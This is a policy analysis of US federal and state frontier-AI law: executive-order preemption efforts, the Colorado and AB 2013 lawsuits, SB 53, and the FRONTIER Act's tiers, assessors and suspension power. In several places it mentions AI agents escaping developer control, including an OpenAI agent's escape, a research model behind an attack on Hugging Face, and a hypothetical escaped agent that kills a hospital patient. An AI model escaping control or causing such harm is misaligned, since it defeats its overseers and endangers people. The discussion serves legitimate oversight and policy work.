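The order's task for the FCC comes closest to replacing state rules with federal ones. The order asks the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace SB 53's requirements for public reports, and perhaps those for confidential reports too.

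The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and Congress has never told it to regulate AI models. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to act. In January 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not regulate internet providers as common carriers, the category that includes telephone companies. A safety-reporting rule for AI developers would be much further from the FCC's usual work than regulating internet providers.

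The FTC has wider authority because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after the order's deadline, it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission would pursue companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives instead of what users request or reasonably expect. Compliance with a state law would not necessarily excuse them. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as an example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

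The argument is that consumers expect an AI system to give its most accurate answer, so a developer deceives them when a state law makes it change that answer to serve another aim. Under this argument, federal law forbids the deception, and state law must give way because the company cannot obey both.

The last step is the weakest. Deception depends on what customers believe, so a company could obey both laws by telling customers that it adjusts certain outputs to comply with state law, unless that disclosure was inadequate. The commission would also have to show that the original answer was more accurate, which is hard when the answer ranks job applicants and nobody knows who would have done the job best.

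Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the commission framed the statement as guidance, not a rule. A court could consider the commission's reasoning but would decide the preemption question for itself. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the commission to withdraw the proposal, arguing that Section 5 does not let it preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. EFF also argued that the policy would violate the First Amendment by having a government body judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

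Even if the FTC's theory succeeded, it would hardly affect SB 53. The law does not require a model to withhold truthful answers, even about how to make a nerve agent. Developers choose their own safeguards and publish descriptions of them, which makes it harder to accuse the companies of hiding what they do.

### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the only state law Trump named in the order. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 despite reservations about its effect on innovation. The act addressed algorithmic discrimination and had little to do with catastrophic risk. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions in areas such as hiring, education and health care, to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. The definition covered both deliberate unequal treatment and unintended effects on protected groups, but exempted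 efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act on 9 April 2026, before it was due to take effect on 30 June. The company claimed that the state was forcing it to rebuild its Grok model around Colorado's idea of fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the suit, and the court allowed it. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional disparities and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

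According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. Its complaint relied on equal protection rather than either of the two grounds the order specifically lists, interference with interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations. An equal protection argument suited a law about discrimination, but it would be of little use against a duty to publish a safety plan.

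Jenner & Block reported that Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court resolved xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which the company would file after the state finished writing its rules. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law on consequential automated decisions, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

The administration thus saw its main target disappear within weeks of going to court, but it was only partly responsible. Colorado legislators had already postponed the act once and were trying to amend it before xAI sued, and the governor had wanted changes from the start. The lawsuit probably made an existing compromise more urgent.

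### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

No federal lawsuit against SB 53 is publicly known. New York's RAISE Act does not bind developers until January 2027, but a challenger could sue sooner, as xAI did in Colorado before that state's act took effect. Published accounts of the Justice Department's two task forces describe no action against either law.

Still, the administration has shown hostility to laws like SB 53. The White House opposed Utah's similar bill in February 2026, and the order's references to compelled disclosure and to a federal reporting standard could both cover SB 53. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a case that a company had already started, but developers have given the government little help against SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the act before it passed, and OpenAI has since proposed strengthening it. A government lawyer who argued that the act is an intolerable burden would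 have to explain why two of the companies it regulates support it.

The order also hasn't stopped states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois and California passed more AI laws in 2026. Six months after the order, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress stalled. Legislators had moved toward more targeted bills, but Levy linked that change to earlier vetoes and resistance from governors, who had thought broader bills too onerous.

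### Interstate commerce after the pork case

Companies can challenge state AI laws in court without help from the White House. Their most far-reaching argument relies on the Commerce Clause. If courts accepted it broadly, states could do little to regulate any product that companies develop once and sell nationwide.

In the Colorado case, xAI objected that the act applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever it was built. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes that argument difficult. California's pork rule applied to farms in Iowa because they wanted to sell in California, and SB 53 applies to a developer in Texas for much the same reason.

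Challengers can also still argue, under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily for the local benefit it brings. In that case, Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. Compliance would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000, and the Court found that burden too heavy for a minor local benefit. In the pork case, six of the nine justices kept some form of this balancing test, and four of those six thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

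SB 53 would probably pass the test. It treats companies in California and elsewhere alike, and writing and posting documents costs a large developer little. A court could also weigh the benefit of preventing mass casualties, although a challenger would question how much a plan that a developer writes for itself does to prevent them. A challenge would be stronger against a state law that forced developers to redesign a model nationwide, and stronger still if several states demanded incompatible designs.

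### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Transparency laws are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion or take a position on a disputed subject, as in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

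The closest current test is xAI's lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported that the company also claimed the law was too vague and took its property without compensation.

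xAI's property claim has a basis in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing them if it had promised to keep them confidential. But a company that hands over data knowing the government may publish it has a much weaker claim. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, so xAI can at least say that it gathered some of its data before California changed the rules.

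On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) cautioned that he had denied emergency relief but had not ruled that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. It also reported that they cited their court's recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Bernal's order was the latest known ruling in early December.

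A California victory in the AB 2013 case would help SB 53, but courts could still strike SB 53 down. SB 53 is safer on trade secrets because it lets developers redact them from published documents, while AB 2013 has no such exception. It is more vulnerable on speech because it requires more than a factual list of datasets. A framework for catastrophic risk includes the developer's judgments about which dangers are serious and how much safety is enough. Courts might uphold the duty to summarize test results but be less willing to make developers explain those judgments. A Ninth Circuit ruling also wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

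A state law that avoids one of these constitutional limits can be more vulnerable to the other. Rules about how companies test or secure their models compel less speech than publication duties do, but may burden interstate commerce more. The states chose transparency laws, which burden commerce lightly but are open to First Amendment challenges because they require companies to publish. If a court struck down the publication duties, it would remove the documents used to judge a developer's conduct under SB 53.

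### Federal oversight in the meantime

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, which provided for reviews of advanced models. Federal experts may learn more from a review than California's officials can from a published report, but developers' participation is voluntary, and the government has no power under the arrangement to stop a release if the results are alarming.

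The same order led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July that uses frontier AI models to find software flaws and warns government and private defenders, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments run it with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure. It may reduce the damage from an AI-assisted attack, but it does not limit how developers build or test their models.

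On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the promises "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but they are not legally enforceable.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable if developers wrote them into their frontier AI frameworks, because SB 53 requires developers to follow those frameworks. Under a moratorium, nobody could enforce that requirement, though the FTC could still bring its own case over a deceptive claim.

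In the STPA handbook's terms, removing state rules without replacing them would mean a control action was *not given when needed*. States could not act, and federal officials would have no binding rule to apply. For a duty already in force, such as following a published framework, the control action would also stop too soon. The moratorium's supporters could answer that Congress could still act, and more easily without fifty state laws to accommodate. But state laws are also one of the main reasons for companies to accept a federal statute, and a company that has already won a ten-year exemption has less to gain from negotiating one.

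The harm from removing state rules would depend on what those rules could have achieved. Suspending SB 53 alone might change few decisions, because it leaves so much to developers. The House moratorium would have had a larger effect, because it also covered rules that states had not yet written. It would have blocked New York's office and Illinois's audits until 2035, along with the power to halt a model in an emergency, which Newsom's advisers recommended in November 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, state legislators could have questioned OpenAI at a hearing, but states could not have enforced a new safety rule for AI developers for another nine years.

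## Federal bills that would replace state rules

The federal proposals of 2025 would have removed state rules without putting anything binding in their place. In 2026, members of Congress proposed that states give up some authority over AI developers and that a federal official gain some. How much authority the states would lose depends largely on whether they could still set stricter rules than the federal one.

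The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. The Federal Meat Inspection Act instead sets a ceiling by forbidding states to impose requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. That wording applies whether or not a state's rules are better, and the Supreme Court relied on it in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) to strike down California's rules on pigs that cannot walk.

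Under a federal floor, a company answers to both the state and federal governments and must meet the stricter standard. If federal officials set their standard too low or fail to enforce it, a state can still act. A federal ceiling gives the company a single set of rules to follow, but only Congress or the federal agency can correct such a mistake. A savings clause can limit a ceiling's reach by preserving some state laws.

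### From the March framework to the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase from Trump's December executive order. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised the framework's urgency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

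Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, drafted her own bill with a section on preemption. Her office's text has seventeen titles and covers many subjects, including some far from catastrophic risk, such as copyright and labels for AI-generated content.

Two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the first detailed trade on 4 June. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have made large frontier developers publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and hire licensed auditors. It would also have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that these provisions borrowed heavily from California,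 New York and Illinois. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described the aim as turning leading state laws into nationwide standards.

In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law that specifically regulated the development of any AI model. The draft exempted general laws, common-law remedies and rules for activities on or after a model's deployment.

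The draft's ban on state rules covered far more companies than its federal duties did. It would have blocked a state rule on how a start-up trains a small model to read X-rays, although the draft's frontier provisions did not apply to that start-up. The timing also favoured developers, who would have had up to a year to publish their frameworks, while the preemption, the framework duty and the audits would all have expired three years after enactment. States would therefore have given up three years of authority in exchange for about two years of federal framework duties.

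Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft turned minimum standards in state law into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Their concern was reasonable because developers build many user safeguards into a model during training, so a company could argue that almost any rule about a chatbot's behaviour regulates its development.

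Two claims in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* do not fit the draft's text. The article reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws, but the draft's phrase "continue in effect" covers existing laws, and SB 53 regulates development by making developers test for danger and protect unreleased model weights. The article also quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who said the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". Most such laws are general or concern products in use, so she overstated the loss, and the draft did offer federal duties in return.

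### Three tiers of developer

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by what they earned and what they spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

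| Tier | Size test over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training a frontier model | Report at release; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

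The spending test covers companies that fall below the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI over three years while earning $60 million would be far below that threshold but count as large under the federal bill. A laboratory with no sales would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold but could not lower them. The bill requires this official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally be a reason to lower the computing threshold, as DeepSeek's R1 illustrated. Because the official could not lower it, only Congress could widen coverage if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

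Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, as in California. Unlike in California, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements would change little if they only repeated the bill's headings, but if they required measurable thresholds, a company could no longer comply by promising "appropriate safeguards".

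The bill also specifies how to count violations, which SB 53 leaves to the courts. Each day of a violation counts as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for each. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

### What the assessors would judge

Large developers would need a yearly audit similar to Illinois's, in which an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company checks whether it substantially complied with its own framework. Very large developers would also need an IVO, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate, which no enacted state law requires.

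An IVO would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the company could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The company would then have 14 days to say what corrections it had made or planned, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether those were enough. If an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to report that within a week of discovering it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

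The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Congress would thus set a standard for acceptable risk, which Illinois left to the developers, but the standard could be permissive. If a model had expected benefits of $300 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $100 billion, so the model would pass a simple comparison of averages. The bill does not prescribe that calculation, and an assessor could give extra weight to disaster. But a company with a very profitable model could argue for accepting a great deal of risk, most of which would fall on other people.

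The bill also does not itself require a developer that receives a bad assessment to make the recommended corrections, though it penalizes one that denies access or fails to respond. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might require the corrections.

IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proved that their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The main sanction would be the loss of their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models that the IVO had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, even when the developer is paying them.

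### Incidents that hurt nobody

The bill uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model. Developers would have 72 hours from when they had grounds to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

Under that definition, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps many of the other losses of control it described to Bonta's office. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies and officials would argue about minor cases. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of internal-use risk every three months, unless they and the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule.

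State attorneys general could opt in to receive all these reports and the IVOs' assessments. Those who opted in could sue developers for penalties and orders to comply, after notifying federal officials where feasible. California's attorney general would in some respects receive more information than he does under SB 53, because the confidential summaries would arrive automatically. But he would be enforcing federal rules, and a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block or suspend his own.

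### The power to suspend a model

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could therefore apply to a model that has never been released, such as the research model behind the July attack. It could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or ways of accessing it.

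The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served an order on 1 March, the process could run as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
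| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on 11 March |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order, supported by written findings |
| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed after 45 days without a final order |
| 13 July | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on fresh findings |

The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would judge the Secretary's own order at the hearing, though the government would have to support the order with adequate evidence. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in effect when the developer filed suit. The emergency power that advisers recommended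 to Newsom would let a developer go to court immediately, so the federal version is harsher on developers at the start.

Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would not bind a third party who had already downloaded the weights and was acting alone.

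The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be imminent, so a Secretary could call a material risk "present" even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably interpret a section on emergency orders as requiring more urgency, but a developer could lose six weeks of business before a court considered the question.

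Supporters of strict regulation have the opposite worry, that a Secretary who answers to the president might never use the power. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section, so if the Secretary hesitated, nobody else in the federal government could act on that ground. Even a willing Secretary would be too slow for some incidents, such as the escape of an OpenAI agent on 20 September.

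### The four conditions for control

Leveson's four conditions for controlling a process show how far the bill goes beyond the enacted state laws.

| Condition | FRONTIER Act | Enacted state laws |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks; assessors ask whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Developers choose their own level of risk |
| Power to affect the system | Suspension of development, deployment or internal use | Mainly penalties |
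| A model of the system | Independent judgments of adequacy, which officials can have checked | Mostly the companies' own accounts; compliance audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Ability to observe | Incident reports without any injury; extra assessments on demand | Narrower incident reports; no official power to demand an adequacy assessment |

The bill would meet all four conditions on paper, which no state law in force or due to take effect does. It may be weakest on the third condition. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for a federal centre to do this work. The July bill authorizes no money for the Under Secretary's office, and its fees cover only the cost of registration. Without expert staff, an official could be unable to interpret an alarming assessment.

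State laws also protect whistleblowers more than the bill does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, whereas SB 53 and the Illinois act protect some employees who report danger. Those state protections would probably survive the bill's preemption clause, which concerns disclosures by developers, not by their staff.

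### Would the clause override SB 53?

Section 9 of the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three became law before the bill was introduced, so whether the clause covers them depends on what "new" means.

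In ordinary English, an obligation that has bound a company since January 2026 is no longer new. The sponsors also dropped the words "continue in effect", which had made it clear that the June draft covered existing laws. Both points suggest that the clause stops future state laws and spares existing ones.

The word "enforce", however, supports reading the clause to cover existing state laws too. If the clause already prevents states from adopting new laws, a ban on enforcement is most useful against laws they adopted earlier. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties, which would give both "new" and "enforce" a purpose. California could then enforce duties that matched the federal ones but nothing beyond them. Congress could write that rule clearly, as it did for slaughterhouses.

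The clause's text gives SB 53 the better argument for survival, which conflicts with the purpose stated in the sponsors' summary. A summary from one member's office is weak evidence of what Congress means, and judges who focus on the text may ignore it. The Supreme Court's guidance is mixed. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), it said that when a preemption clause has two plausible meanings, courts ordinarily prefer the one that disfavours preemption. But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it applied no presumption against preemption to an express preemption clause. If Congress passed the July wording unchanged, developers and states could litigate the meaning of this one adjective for years.

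Illinois would have a harder case than California. It enacted its audit requirement in 2026, but developers don't have to comply until January 2028. If the federal bill became law in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit is a new obligation, even under the reading that exempts older laws.

Under the bill's July text, preemption would last until Congress changed the law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the bill at a debate on 1 December. That time limit comes from the June draft.

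The preemption clause, Section 9, has no delayed start, so it would also take effect before most of the federal duties. Developers would have a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on work. If the clause covers SB 53, neither state nor federal law might require a developer to publish a framework for up to a year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

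### From ceiling to floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would turn section 9 into "floor preemption". As Broadband Breakfast described it, the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

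Four state rules show what the changes between June and November would mean. SB 53's framework duty and Illinois's audit requirement are real. The third is a hypothetical law that lets a state official halt a dangerous model, and the fourth is a rule that requires chatbots to respond safely when a minor mentions self-harm.

| State rule | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
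| SB 53's framework duty | Mostly barred for three years | Publishing barred if the clause reaches existing laws; following the framework is arguable | Stands where it is more protective |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Mostly barred for three years | Squarely within the auditing area; barred if "new" | Uncertain, because the federal audit is so similar |
| Power to halt a model | Barred during development; allowed after deployment | Not expressly barred; a court might still find a conflict | Stands if it counts as more protective |
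| Chatbot rule for minors | Allowed for products in use | Expressly allowed | Presumably allowed |

In the July bill, the transparency area covers a developer's disclosure of its policies and test results. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose its framework and to follow it. California could argue that the duty to follow a framework isn't a disclosure rule and so isn't preempted. A developer would answer that the two duties make up a single scheme.

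Surprisingly, the July bill would leave a state's strongest possible power untouched while perhaps removing its mildest. The shutdown law requires no disclosure, outside audit or incident report, so it falls outside all three barred areas. The bill's statement that only the Secretary may restrict a model applies only to federal officials. A developer could still argue that a state order upset the balance Congress had struck with its 45- and 90-day limits, much as Honda successfully argued about airbags in *Geier*. If a state also required an IVO to verify that the shutdown mechanism worked, as Newsom proposed, that requirement would fall within the barred auditing area.

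State rules for minors are the safest from federal preemption. The July bill exempts state laws that specifically protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems, with no condition on how the developer builds the model. It exempts ordinary consumer protection rules only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, testing or release.

A federal floor would let states keep stricter rules, but it can be hard to tell which rule is stricter. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours, but only when somebody is hurt. Its deadline is stricter than the federal bill's 72 hours, but it covers fewer incidents. Judges comparing whole statutes would have to decide which difference mattered more. If they compared individual duties instead, the state could keep its 24-hour deadline for injuries while the federal rule covered everything else. Federal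 health-privacy rules compare individual provisions and define what makes a state provision "more stringent", and Trahan's final text would need something similar.

### Supporters, critics and the next Congress

Several critics of the June draft came to support the July bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed it once the preemption covered only catastrophic-risk issues, according to the Office of Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it much better than the June draft but said important issues remained. Trahan's office collected these endorsements, so they don't measure overall opinion. ARI acknowledged improvements but still objected to the preemption.

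Some critics accept part of the bill's division of authority between the federal government and the states. At the December debate, Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides authority in roughly the same way, although Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own Utah bill on frontier models. EPIC's Alan Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts, without a broad preemption clause.

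Republicans and the industry have less reason to support a floor. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Under a floor, a developer would have to follow both the federal act and any stricter state law. Schruers said in the same debate that preemption was not an objective in itself and that what mattered was a harmonized national approach, which a floor does not guarantee. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes when Politico reported on them, and Trahan may proceed without him.

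The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan. It lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, so they can prevent a floor vote in either chamber on a federal ceiling on state rules.

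Democrats cannot easily enact a law alone, because they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Trahan's floor would therefore need some Republican support and probably the signature of Trump, who has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. A compromise might give companies a ceiling on a few narrow subjects, such as the format and timing of reports, and leave states free to go further on the rest. Without a compromise, the state laws will remain the only binding rules written specifically for frontier developers.

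## Two governments over one developer: conflict, duplication and gaps

From January 2027, three states will have frontier AI laws in force, and Congress could add a federal law or replace the state laws with one. Trade groups object to the overlap. Engineers who study accidents also distrust overlapping controllers, but they worry just as much about gaps where no controller acts.

### What goes wrong with several controllers

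Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied accidents in the steel industry, found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where different groups worked on the same thing, though such areas were a small part of the whole. One danger is that the groups give conflicting orders. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in Germany. The airliner's warning system instructed its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, while the cargo jet descended on instructions from its own warning system. The collision killed 71 people, as Johnson recounts in *Linate and Überlingen*. Either instruction to the airliner's crew might have prevented the collision if it had been the only one they received.

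Controllers who share a task may also duplicate each other's work, which wastes money and can create false confidence. Before the loss of the Milstar satellite, nobody tested the launch vehicle's software with the actual data for the flight, because everyone assumed someone else had. At one steel plant, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to fix it.

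American drug regulation had a gap of this kind for years. States license pharmacies, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug manufacturers. The New England Compounding Center held a pharmacy licence in Massachusetts but made drugs in bulk and shipped them nationwide. Both governments knew of problems at the company. After meeting the state's pharmacy board in 2003, FDA officials concluded that the state was better placed to act. In 2006 the board settled with the company without suspending its licence. In 2012 the company's contaminated steroid injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis and other infections. Federal health officials counted 753 patients, 64 of whom died. Adding a third regulator would have helped little unless someone had also decided which regulator was responsible for closing the company.

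### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule argue that differences among state rules are expensive, and that the expense slows AI development or drives companies out of some states. They conclude that one federal rule would be better. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress from a group of advocacy organizations, asked for temporary preemption while Congress works out a lasting framework, and warned that fragmented rules threaten national security.

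Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that a company operating nationwide effectively has to follow the most restrictive state's law everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If every developer follows the strictest state's law, developers already have a single rule, and the real objection is that California or New York wrote it. The patchwork argument holds only if a company cannot obey the states' rules together, or if obeying them separately is expensive.

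### One incident, three filings

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a large developer in 2027 and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. At noon on Monday 7 June, the developer discovers this and has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it count? | Yes, as a loss of control that caused a death | Yes, on the same ground | Yes, on the same ground |
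| Deadline | 22 June, 15 days after discovery | Noon on 10 June, 72 hours after reasonable belief | Noon on 10 June, 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| If people are still in danger | An appropriate authority within 24 hours | An appropriate authority within 24 hours | An appropriate authority within 24 hours |

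No two of these three laws require incompatible acts. The developer could satisfy all three by sending one document to four offices by noon on 10 June. California allows up to 15 days, so the developer can file there early. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a reporting form with the same four items as California's.

The state laws are similar by design. According to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace its whole text with California's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* noted that California's law was also a model for the Illinois act. Where the laws still differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the fullest requirement. For example, Illinois requires the risk summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable,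 and a developer can use the same file in the other states.

Duplication is a fairer complaint. Illinois and New York will both require large developers to pay a share of the regulator's costs and to file a statement of who owns them, every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. If all fifty states set up a $5 million office and five developers split the bills equally, each developer would pay $50 million a year. That is 0.125 percent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but 10 percent for one at the $500 million threshold. The fifty offices would also compete for the same few experts.

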